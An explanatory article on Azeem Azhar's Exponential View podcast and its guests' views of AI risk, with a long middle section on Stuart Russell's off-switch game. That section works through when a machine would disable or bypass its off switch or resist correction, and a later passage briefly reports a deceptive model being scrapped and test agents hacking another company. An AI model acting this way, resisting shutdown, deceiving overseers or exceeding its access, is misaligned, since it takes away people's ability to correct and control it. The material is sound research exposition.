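# Azeem Azhar's Exponential View podcast and its conversations on AI risk

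## What is Exponential View, and who listens to it?

Exponential View is a podcast about new technology and its effects on business, politics and society. Azeem Azhar, a British writer and entrepreneur, has hosted it since 2016. For most of that time he has interviewed scientists, company founders, officials and writers for about forty minutes each. The show covers many subjects, and artificial intelligence (AI) has been one of them since the early years. Azhar's guests have included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who thinks that advanced AI could escape human control, and others who think such fears distract from harms AI is already causing. The podcast grew out of a newsletter of the same name, which Azhar still writes.

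Azhar began as a journalist. He covered technology at The Guardian and The Economist, according to Asians in Tech's short online profile, *Azeem Azhar*, and was The Economist's first internet correspondent, according to Google Play's author biography, also titled *Azeem Azhar*. He later held strategy and innovation jobs at the BBC and Reuters. In 2009 he founded PeerIndex, a company that analysed social media, which Brandwatch bought in 2014. He sent the first Exponential View newsletter in 2015. His book was published in September 2021, as *Exponential* in Britain and *The Exponential Age* in the United States. He also invests in start-ups, including AI companies, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Azeem Azhar* (2022), so he has some ties to the industry whose executives he interviews.

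### The vocabulary

In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same proportion in every period, so the absolute steps keep getting larger. At 10 percent a year, it becomes about 2.6 times as large in ten years; at 40 percent, about 29 times. Azhar applies the word to technologies such as AI, solar power and batteries, whose performance or price has improved in roughly this way. He uses "exponential gap" to mean the distance between these fast-improving technologies and the slower-changing institutions that have to cope with them.

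Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Azhar was already discussing it on the show in 2020 with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Since 2023, people on the show have usually meant these models when they talk about AI.

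AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. This is difficult because developers have to give the system a measurable target, which seldom matches exactly what they want. For example, software trained to pick applicants who resemble a firm's past hires may do exactly that and so repeat the firm's old prejudices. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The two ideas overlap, but biased hiring software is badly aligned without threatening anyone's survival, and a perfectly obedient system could still help someone build a weapon that threatens humanity's survival.

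Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build its own more capable successors. It matters in debates about risk because AI might then improve faster than people can supervise it. Techno-optimism is the view that technology does much more good than harm and that people can manage its problems.

### Ten years of episodes

*Azeem Azhar's Exponential View* has been active since 2016, according to the podcast's 2025 page in Apple's directory. This fits with Azhar looking back on six years of episodes in June 2022. People often place the start around 2018, but Apple's directory is more reliable here.

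The titles of the early interviews named the subject and the guest. An old list from Exponential View includes Andrew Yang on automation and basic income, the investor Reid Hoffman on the political economy of Silicon Valley, Kai-Fu Lee on China as an AI superpower, and Mariarosaria Taddeo on AI and warfare. The show therefore covered the dangers of AI before it had a large partner, though the dangers in these titles are those of war and economic upheaval.

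That partner arrived in April 2019, when the podcast joined HBR Presents, a network of business podcasts curated by the editors of Harvard Business Review (HBR). The season then running was about AI, and on 18 April HBR played one of its interviews on its own flagship podcast, IdeaCast. In it, Azhar and the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson discussed professional and ethical standards for the industry. IdeaCast's listeners heard where to find the rest in the introduction (Azhar, 2019, *HBR Presents*). In the autumn Azhar (2019), in *Introducing Season 4*, described the show as a bridge between "two cultures", technology and science on one side and business and society on the other. Season 4 opened on 2 October, the date of an interview with Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, about governing in the age of AI.

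Exponential View covered much more than AI in these years. Azhar released twenty episodes between 22 January and 20 May 2020, and only three had AI as their main subject, judging by the programme notes to *Azeem Azhar's Exponential View*. Much of that spring was devoted to the pandemic. Azhar spoke to Yaneer Bar-Yam, a complexity scientist who wanted governments to crush the curve of infections rather than just flatten it, and to Kersti Kaljulaid, then president of Estonia, about running a state online during a lockdown. Other episodes dealt with ageing, clean energy, welfare and the Nasdaq stock exchange. Programme notes like these are a good guide to the topics discussed, but not to what anyone concluded.

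The podcast's output peaked in 2021, with 39 episodes. On 22 June 2022, after more than 160 episodes, Azhar announced in *Azeem Azhar's Exponential View* that he was taking a break to think about what the conversations had taught him and his team. Nothing new appeared for over ten months. When he returned on 3 May 2023, ChatGPT had made AI a daily news story, and he began by re-releasing four old interviews with AI researchers and executives in ten days. Later in May he released four commentaries, each seven to ten minutes long, on how large language models might affect jobs, the web and the economy. November's episodes were a second batch of repeats, under the heading of AI safety.

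New interviews resumed on 6 December 2023, when the journalist Karen Hao explained the upheaval at OpenAI. Azhar introduced each interview in this run by saying that AI was "on every business leader's agenda", and most guests came from companies or spoke about using AI at work. Andrew Ng, an AI scientist and entrepreneur, discussed the mistakes organisations make when they adopt AI. Alex Kendall talked about self-driving cars, and the cardiologist Eric Topol talked about medicine. The run ended on 7 February 2024, after seven interviews and one solo forecast.

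The show then went silent for a second long period, which accounts of it tend to omit. About nine months later, the February episode was still the newest in a directory listing for *Exponential View with Azeem Azhar*. The episode order on Deezer's page for *Azeem Azhar's Exponential View* shows that the feed resumed with a joint episode with Cleaning Up, an energy podcast, and a set of interviews titled "AI in 2025". After that, the show focused on interviews in 2025. *What I learned from the world's leading minds in 2025* (Azhar, 2025) reviews the year and draws on eleven guests, including the economist Tyler Cowen, the China analyst Dan Wang and Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare.

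In January and February 2026 the show had many guests, including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI; Peter McCrory, the head of economics at Anthropic; and a panel of four with a moderator. From March Azhar mostly spoke alone, often about how he works with AI, and some of the newer episodes were clearly made primarily as videos. On 2 December 2026 Apple's page for *Azeem Azhar's Exponential View* listed eight recent episodes at the top, and Azhar was the only named speaker in seven of them. The exception was a live conversation with the economics writer Noah Smith on 5 November. The list has no episodes between 4 June and 22 October. Another directory's page for the podcast counted 229 episodes, or roughly 150 hours, by May 2026. That page gives the usual interval between episodes as two weeks, but this is an average, and some gaps are much longer.

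### What the Harvard link meant

The Harvard Business Review name gave Exponential View some authority, but HBR's partners made the programmes in its podcast network. HBR's editors vetted the shows before admitting them, and HBR said in its announcement of the network that it would offer partners distribution, advertising sales and help in building an audience. Exponential View was one of four shows at the launch. The others were After Hours and Cold Call, both hosted from Harvard Business School, and FOMO Sapiens, an interview show about how leaders choose between opportunities.

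Membership in HBR Presents could bring a show more listeners. HBR reported that downloads of After Hours had grown by 700 percent since it joined as a pilot in October 2018, but gave no starting figure, so the growth may have started from a small base. Membership also brought the kind of listener that companies selling to managers want to reach. Sponsors of HBR's own podcasts included American Express, Deloitte Digital and LinkedIn. As late as April 2024, Apple's page for *Azeem Azhar's Exponential View* carried the label "HBR Presents" and a disclaimer that the views of hosts, guests and callers were "not those of Harvard Business Review". A guest's warning about AI on the podcast was therefore not a position of HBR or Harvard University.

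The business setting probably affected how AI risk came up. When the interviews resumed in December 2023, one of the questions Azhar set for the series was how to make sure "the AI systems you deploy are harmless and trustworthy". That is a sensible question for a manager, but it is about products a firm has bought. It doesn't address whether anyone should be building more powerful systems, which a manager can do little about.

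The podcast's link with Harvard Business Review (HBR) has almost certainly lapsed. Apple's 2025 page no longer had the label or the disclaimer, and its copyright line named EPIIPLUS1 Ltd. The production credits for the 2026 episodes list EPIIPLUS1 and a firm called Baba Films, not HBR. In December 2026 Apple's page still had a row of other podcasts headed "More From Harvard Business Review", but a leftover entry in Apple's catalogue would explain that row, and it is weak evidence against the credits. Descriptions of Exponential View as an HBR podcast were right for 2019 to early 2024 and are now out of date.

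Exponential View is also confused with *Exponentially with Azeem Azhar*, a television show and podcast that Azhar made with Bloomberg Originals, the video arm of the news company. It ran for eight weekly episodes from 6 September 2023, and its guests included Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the investor Vinod Khosla. Azhar (2023) released a two-minute trailer for it, *Introducing Exponentially with Azeem Azhar*, on the Exponential View feed, which helps explain why people mix the two up. Altman spoke to Azhar on Exponential View in 2020 and on the Bloomberg programme in 2023, so any quotation from him needs a date and a programme.

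### How many people does it reach?

The best audience figures are for the newsletter, but they are too inconsistent to show a trend. Diversion Books' *Azeem Azhar*, a page from his American publisher, gives 45,000 readers, and the biography on Google Play gives nearly 200,000. Neither is dated. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy gave a figure of more than 200,000 in May 2022, yet two years later Azhar celebrated his 100,000th subscriber on Substack, the platform that sends out the newsletter. The most likely explanation is that only the higher counts included people who get it through LinkedIn.

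Exponential View (2024) published Azhar's own breakdown of subscribers on 14 May 2024: 100,000 on Substack, several thousand more through companies, and nearly 200,000 on LinkedIn, for a total of around 300,000 mailboxes. Someone who signs up on both Substack and LinkedIn counts twice in that total, and many newsletters go unopened. By June 2026 the Substack figure had passed 155,000, but Azhar gave no new total with it, so his latest overall figure is still the one from May 2024.

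The podcast seems to have no public download count. Rephonic, an analytics company, shows the listener estimates on its page *Azeem Azhar's Exponential View* only to paying customers. The two million monthly downloads in HBR's 2019 announcement were for three podcasts that HBR produced itself. On 2 December 2026, Apple's page had an average of 4.9 out of 5 from 608 ratings, and Rephonic, which pools several platforms, has the same average from about 2,000. The average means little because people who rate a podcast are mostly people who like it. The number of ratings is a slightly better clue, and suggests a loyal audience of moderate size.

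In April and May 2026 the show ranked between 68th and 99th among technology podcasts on Apple's British chart, according to mypodcastdata's *Azeem Azhar's Exponential View*, and in February and March it ranked between 44th and 50th on Spotify's. Earlier, when the show had 207 episodes, Rephonic listed it at 33rd in Britain and 126th in the United States. These ranks cover only one category and move with the release schedule, but they suggest that the show is stronger in Britain than elsewhere. Rephonic also lists the podcasts with the most similar audiences, including the a16z Podcast, from a venture capital firm, the Dwarkesh Podcast and No Priors. If that is right, many of Azhar's listeners already follow the AI industry closely and had heard about its risks before he discussed them.

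The evidence for the podcast's influence is even weaker than the evidence for its audience size. A small audience of ministers and chief executives could have more influence than a large one of casual listeners, but nobody has published a breakdown of who listens. The guest list, which includes a former prime minister and the heads of several AI companies, shows that Azhar has access to powerful people, but not that such people listen. Listeners' own accounts are scattered and personal. One British reviewer on Chartable wrote in 2021 that no podcast had done more for their career. Another, a month later, praised the show but complained that it sometimes avoided tough questions, and guessed that corporate press offices would not approve the interviews otherwise.

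## What did Stuart Russell bring to the show?

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared on Exponential View on 26 June 2019, two months after the podcast joined HBR Presents. The episode ran about 48 minutes. In *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Azhar (2019) introduced him as coauthor of "the standard text on AI", a textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. The credential mattered because some of the best-known warnings about AI around 2015 had come from people outside the field, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and some AI researchers dismissed them.

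In the longer version of the episode notes, Azhar also calls Russell the first signatory of a 2015 open letter that asked researchers to ensure "that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". The episode takes its title from that phrase. The notes list four topics: the nature of intelligence and how to re-create it in machines, algorithmic fairness and regulation, embodied intelligence, and the use of AI to reach the United Nations' development goals. The list does not include the loss of human control, the danger Russell is best known for warning about, though the notes also mention "possible AI futures".

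The reading list deals more directly with that danger. It includes an Aeon article on moral technology, a 2015 profile of Russell in Quanta Magazine, the Future of Life Institute's research priorities, published with the open letter, and Russell's piece "The Long-Term Future of AI". He had given a lecture with nearly the same title in Cambridge in 2015. In *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, Krakovna (2015) writes that the lecture covered containment and value alignment, and that Russell argued AI needed "a fundamental reorientation of the field".

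These notes are the only text record of the episode, so the argument below comes from Russell's papers and other interviews. His book-length account of it, *Human Compatible*, came out in October 2019, according to McKinsey Global Institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*. That was about four months after the episode.

### The trouble with a fixed goal

AI researchers have mostly built systems that take an objective from a person and find ways to achieve it. This works for the board game Go, where the rules are known and winning is precisely defined, but less well for a taxi. In Carroll's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 podcast interview, Russell points out that "take me to the airport" does not mean "at all costs". If an earthquake brings down the Bay Bridge, the passenger doesn't want a 200-mile detour that ends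 an hour after the flight has left. A human driver knows when to give up, but a machine whose fixed objective is to reach the airport has no reason to.

Russell takes his idea of rational behaviour from economics. Suppose someone prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage. That person would pay for one swap after another and end up with the pizza they started with. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who avoids such traps acts as if they were maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. No real machine does this perfectly, because the exact calculation could take longer than the universe will last, but Russell expects machines to get closer to it than people do. Omissions from a machine's utility function matter more as the machine gets better at maximising it.

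Russell calls this the problem of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then lost his food, drink and family. In an interview reported by InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he explained that a robot that can only roll around a laboratory can safely take an order to go to the lift, since its designers can foresee most of what it might do. He said they can't do this for a robot with a wide range of actions in the real world.

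The obvious remedy is to switch the machine off, as the mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951, but a machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to disable its off switch if it expects a person to use it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell coauthored, explains that a machine cannot achieve its objective, whatever the objective is, while it is off. In Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine may therefore resist even if nobody programs it to preserve itself, contrary to what some AI researchers have argued.

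In Russell's alternative, the machine aims to satisfy a person's preferences but starts out uncertain what they are, and it treats the person's behaviour as evidence of them. Researchers call this set-up an assistance game. If the person reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine was about to do something the person doesn't want.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game with one human and one robot. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both get the same payoff because the robot's aim is to benefit the human, but only the human knows how good the action is.

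To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the human always judges correctly, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Waiting beats the next best choice by 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even a robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good therefore gains nothing by disabling the switch.

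But people make mistakes. If the human errs with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 this falls to 2, the value of acting at once, and above 0.4 the robot does better by ignoring the human. If the person pressed the switch on a coin toss, the press would carry no information about whether the action was good, and waiting would be worth only 1.

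When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer only if the human's error rate is below the robot's own estimate of the probability that the action is bad. If it is 60 percent confident that the action is good, it should defer to a human who is wrong less than four times in ten. At 99 percent confidence, the human must be wrong less than once in a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where deference would be a mistake: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But by the same arithmetic, a robot that is confident and wrong may refuse to defer to a human who is right.

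A fixed error rate is cruder than the pattern they studied, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. For that case they assume that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², and they derive the incentive to wait:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human responds to the merits of the action. The second is what the robot loses when the human overrules it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, so it also covers the example above.

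Designers cannot make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows almost nothing about what people want is safe to switch off but not very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the machine's model is wrong

The proof assumes that the robot has the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where it doesn't. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for the assistance game.) A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the robot scores the −50 outcome as +54.

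The faulty machine picks the risky action whatever the human says, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. It can learn exactly which kind of human it is dealing with and still pick that action, because the error is in how it values the answer. The disaster happens 5 percent of the time and lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, enough to make the whole game a loss for the human. A shutdown command does not help, because the machine treats it as more evidence.

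Carey then tried some repairs. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command makes the game worth 0.9 to the human again, but only if the machine cannot avoid the situations in which the command works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a healthy machine shut down. Compensating the machine for exactly what it would lose by shutting down, called utility indifference, works when avoiding the button would leave the machine worse off, but fails when avoiding it brings even a tiny gain. Carey concluded that designers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. He thought such a system quite feasible within Russell's framework, so he was arguing more for a backup than for abandoning the approach.

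Researchers close to Russell accepted this point. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites Carey for the finding that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. One of its two authors, Andrew Critch, worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell co-founded, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances*.

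Russell has replied to an objection closely related to Carey's, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that had also supported Carey's work. Astral Codex Ten published the exchange in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). MIRI argued that a machine could refuse to shut down, learn all it can about people, and then pursue its own flawed version of what they want. The 2016 paper had already included a similar concession, that if the machine has other ways to learn about the objective, it may have an incentive to disable the switch first and find out later.

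Russell replied that a machine which starts with a wide range of possible goals, and narrows them gradually, should never become certain of a terrible one unless its designers gave every better goal a probability of zero. He added that a goal just 0.1 percent off the true one would still give people at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they would manage unaided. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered that the machine doesn't need to be certain to stop gathering evidence. It will stop once more evidence is not worth the effort, and its best guess by then may still be far from what people value. He said it could also foresee that moment and resist shutdown long before reaching it.

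The disagreement is over whether a machine can end up with a wrong model that no evidence will correct. Russell's reply works for a machine that starts with a broad enough range of possible human values, but it doesn't resolve Carey's example, in which a typing error gave the true goal a probability of zero. Carey also noted that reasoning over every possible set of human values is computationally intractable, so real designers will have to take shortcuts, and any shortcut may leave out the right values. There is therefore still a case for a separate, simple off switch.

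There is also a practical objection, raised by Astral Codex Ten, that nobody knew how to put this kind of uncertainty into a system trained by deep learning, the method behind today's large language models. Russell agreed that this was true of deep learning on its own, but thought future systems might combine it with methods that are easier to program. Until they do, the theorem won't describe how chatbots are designed.

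Russell has also helped find limits to his own result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which he coauthored, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the machine knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

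| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even a perfectly helpful machine with a perfectly rational user sometimes bypasses the switch. Giving the person more information can make the machine defer less.

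Later work has looked for ways around such limits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities, one of which penalises any first move that permanently removes future options, and proves that these keep the machine correctable in a version of Garber's game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) deals with the learning step. If the best action for one goal is also a best action for another, a machine that only watches that action can never be sure which goal the person has. For example, a machine that only sees someone walk to the kitchen can't tell whether they want tea or lunch.

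### What Russell has argued since

By 2025 Russell was talking about governments as much as AI design. Faggella (2025) interviewed him for *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* when he was president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They discussed the race between companies and the international rules that might restrain it. In another interview with Faggella, *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Russell compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing although all would be better off if everyone stopped. He wanted governments to set red lines they can enforce.

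Russell's language became sharper in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said in remarks carried by Fortune (2026) that governments that let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" were failing in their duty. In the same interview, which Business Recorder also published as *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he said he believed the head of each main AI company wanted to "disarm" but could not do so alone.

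In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. His target was narrower than that headline suggests. According to InternetUA's account of the interview, he regrets having introduced the term "value alignment" in 2014, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. This fits his older argument about the off-switch game, in which the machine is safe because it *doesn't* know exactly what people want.

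He also criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development, and called instead for compulsory state certification before a model goes on sale, as with passenger aircraft. In a January interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he had said that companies should have to prove their systems safe and beneficial. He admitted there that "safe", though fairly easy to define for an aircraft, is hard to define for AI, so a certifying agency would first have to decide what to test for.

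## How did other guests describe the dangers of AI?

Russell worries mainly about a machine that pursues the wrong goal too well. Most of Azhar's other guests worried more about the people who build and use AI, who might copy old prejudices into it, release it carelessly or blame it for their own decisions. The best place to compare these guests is in five old interviews that Azhar repeated in November 2023, billed as conversations with "leading AI safety experts" (Azhar, 2023, *Azeem's Picks*).

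| Guest | Repeat | First broadcast | Position at first broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumman Chowdhury | 1 November | 16 June 2021 | Director of machine learning ethics, Twitter |
| Meredith Whittaker | 8 November | 20 November 2019 | Co-director, AI Now Institute |
| Joanna Bryson | 15 November | 10 April 2019 | Associate professor, University of Bath |
| Murray Shanahan | 22 November | 1 December 2021 | Professor, Imperial College London, and researcher at DeepMind |
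| Fei-Fei Li | 29 November | 13 May 2020 | Professor, Stanford University |

All five conversations took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the notes for the repeats, Azhar lists three topics for each guest. Six of the fifteen concern bias or how companies run themselves, and the rest range from computer vision to whether high salaries for AI engineers hold back research. None is about people losing control of an AI system, though the subject may still have come up on air.

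### Who is responsible when software decides?

In the original 2019 episode of Exponential View's *Designing Responsible AI*, Bryson called for stronger professional standards for the engineers who design intelligent systems. She and Azhar also discussed who sets a system's goals and the risks of anthropomorphising AI, or treating machines as people. For example, if a bank's software refuses someone a loan and the bank replies that the algorithm decided, the customer has nobody to argue with. Bryson holds that a person or an organisation always has to answer for what a machine does. On a different podcast, in Plutopia News Network's *Joanna Bryson*, she describes the threat more generally as people taking over the world, or corrupting large parts of it, "by pretending that robots are responsible".

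That is hard to enforce if nobody can tell why the machine did it. A neural network reaches its answer by combining a huge set of numbers, none of which can be read as a reason, so the bank may not be able to explain its refusal. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people some rights to information about automated decisions, and the interview covered the litigation over what counts as an explanation.

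Bryson returned in August 2019 for an episode on governance with the computer scientist De Kai. They discussed why rule-based systems fail to protect people from the unintended consequences of technology. This is similar to Russell's reason for distrusting fixed goals. They also discussed what role the leading technology companies should play in regulating their own industry.

The reading list for Bryson's first interview included "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The essay contains his well-known example of a superintelligent machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make them. When Azhar repeated the interview as a talk about AI safety, he dropped the essay from the list. The new list had a blog post by Bryson on AI and intellectual property, and an article by Azhar about an AI race.

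### Can companies police themselves?

Chowdhury discussed the damage that ordinary software can do when companies and public bodies apply it to millions of people. The notes to Exponential View's *How to Practice Responsible AI* call unchecked algorithms "a serious threat to our society" and give predictive policing and automated credit scoring as examples. She wanted organisations to change from the top, adopt new measures of success, and give people ways to get bad decisions corrected. New measures matter because a team judged only on speed or profit has little reason to look for bias.

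She gave an example from her own employer, Twitter. Its software chose which part of a photograph to show in the feed, and users complained that it favoured white faces over those of people of colour. Twitter's ethics team audited the software, found a small bias of that kind and published the results.

Whittaker was more sceptical. She had helped organise the Google walkout of November 2018, an employee protest against the company's handling of discrimination and harassment. The notes for Azhar's *AI, Accountability, and Power* list "whether ethics officers can actually influence firms and their products" as a topic but don't include her answer. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, the research centre she co-founded, she says, "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue." She blames the power of shareholders.

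Whittaker's other concern was discrimination inside the companies. *Discriminating Systems*, an AI Now report on the episode's reading list, treats bias in AI and discrimination in the AI workforce as a single problem. Developers choose the data and decide which errors are serious, so a team of similar people can easily miss a fault that affects only people unlike them. Whittaker also wanted companies to recognise the "shadow workforce" behind AI, such as the people who label training data for low pay. She hoped reform would come partly from technology workers, who can refuse to build things.

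Events at Google and Twitter mostly support her view. Google set up an outside ethics council in 2019 and soon disbanded it. According to the AI Now Institute, Whittaker said Google told her she would have to "abandon" her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Timnit Gebru had just lost her job as co-leader of Google's AI ethics team when MIT Technology Review (2020) interviewed her in December 2020. Elon Musk laid off Chowdhury's team at Twitter soon after he bought the company in 2022. These cases are few, and they made the news because they went badly, but in each one the company could end the scrutiny when it chose to. Ethics officers can improve a product, as the Twitter audit suggests, but they depend on the goodwill of the managers they are supposed to check.

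Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft who appeared in April 2021, argued that governments should regulate AI as strictly as aviation and medicines. She was talking about the labour, data and raw materials that go into AI. Russell made the same comparison with aircraft in 2026, but he was worried about losing control of AI.

### Human values and artificial bodies

Li came closest of the five to discussing AI alignment. She had led the creation of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that helped bring about the deep learning boom, and by 2020 she was working on AI for health care. Her first interview covered why machine values must mirror human values and how to build in that connection. It also covered how naive she and the industry had been early on about the dangers of facial recognition, so she put some of the responsibility on researchers like herself. She thought people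 who build medical AI should work with doctors and patients, not just medical data.

That advice helps, but "human values" is ambiguous because people want different things. Suppose a sensor in an old woman's home can detect a fall. Her daughter may want it running all day, while the woman may want it off in the bathroom. A machine that mirrors human values still has to mirror particular people's values, and Russell's assistance game doesn't settle whose wishes should take priority either.

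Shanahan's topics included hardly anything about danger. He and Azhar discussed where AI had beaten expectations, where it had fallen short, and whether an AGI might need a body that can sense the world to reach its full potential. The argument for a body is that common sense may depend on physical experience. A child learns from spilling a drink that a cup without a lid will spill, and a program that has only read about cups may lack that understanding. If Shanahan was right, AGI and any dangers unique to it might have to wait for better robots.

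He raised this as a possibility in 2021, and AI has since advanced a long way without a body. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A body may still help with physical tasks, but much intellectual work has turned out not to need one.

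### Does all this count as AI safety?

There is a good case for using the term as broadly as Azhar did. Safety in other fields covers everyday accidents as well as catastrophes, and a diagnostic program that misses disease in darker skin is unsafe in the ordinary sense. Such systems harm people who are alive now, and the managers in Azhar's audience can help them. The habits managers develop in doing so are also useful for more powerful systems, since a company that can't identify who approved its hiring software is unlikely to keep good control of a thousand AI agents.

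Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher at the software company Hugging Face, took a stronger position in January 2024. According to the episode notes, she and Azhar discussed how focusing on existential risks was making it harder to deal with AI's immediate risks. This is possible because attention and money are limited, but the notes include no evidence that it had happened.

The argument against the broad label is that the problems need different solutions. A bias audit relies on software behaving the same way in use as it did in the test. That is a reasonable assumption for a credit-scoring formula, but not for a system that can tell when someone is testing it and has a reason to behave differently. A more diverse team or a better complaints procedure wouldn't solve that problem.

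The label also had a narrower meaning by then. Azhar's series began on the day the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which dealt with the most capable AI models, including the risk of losing control of them. Listeners to the series would have learned a lot about discrimination but very little about what the politicians were discussing.

An incident in 2026 shows why it helps to keep both meanings. Axios (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents went rogue during testing and hacked Hugging Face, Luccioni's employer at the time of her interview. No bias audit would have prevented that, but someone still has to decide who is responsible for what the agents did, an issue Bryson had been talking about since 2019. Azhar's broad definition was therefore defensible, but his selection was lopsided. He left an archived interview with Russell out of both batches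 of AI repeats that year.

### Karen Hao on the crisis at OpenAI

A week after the last repeat, Azhar turned to a danger that was in the news. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. He was back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the commercial company, and its members were supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit.

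In Exponential View's *Understanding the Schism at OpenAI* (2023), the journalist Karen Hao and Azhar discussed the company's ideological split, the power struggle that accompanied it, and what the crisis might mean for regulation. Hao had just written about the crisis for The Atlantic with Charlie Warzel. Tech Policy Press, which interviewed her about the same events, says the article drew on ten current and former employees. In a short post, *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, the software developer Willison read the article as strong support for the theory that Altman was fired because of a conflict between people at OpenAI who wanted to sell products quickly and others who wanted more safety research and slower progress towards AGI.

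OpenAI later gave a different explanation. In March 2024 it published a summary of a review by an outside law firm, which concluded that the cause was a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not concerns about product safety. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and former employees may have had grievances. Both accounts could be partly true, since people who disagree about safety for years may well stop trusting each other.

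The outcome matters more to Whittaker's question than the cause. An ethics officer can only advise, but this board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and it still couldn't uphold the dismissal when employees and investors opposed it. It is hard to see how an ethics department could restrain the company if OpenAI's board couldn't.

### Dario Amodei on the Bloomberg programme

Azhar interviewed Dario Amodei about safe AI for *Exponentially*, a Bloomberg series separate from the podcast. The official description of the interview, *Can We Build Safe AI?*, says only that the two explored what building safe AI might take. *How to Make Sure Artificial Intelligence Doesnt Go Bad* (2024), an anonymous repost of what looks like Bloomberg's blurb, adds that Amodei says AI development is moving too fast, but that he sees a way to build models that are helpful, honest and harmless.

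Amodei explained this difficulty in other interviews. In one that Fortune (2023) published that September, he said that adding computing power makes a model more capable but doesn't determine what its values should be, so developers have to work on those separately. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, he said that his company grows its models more than it builds them. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each instruction and can look up the one that went wrong. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers improve, and nobody chooses those numbers one by one, so the developers may not know what else the model has learned. Amodei also named people's use of the models as a danger.

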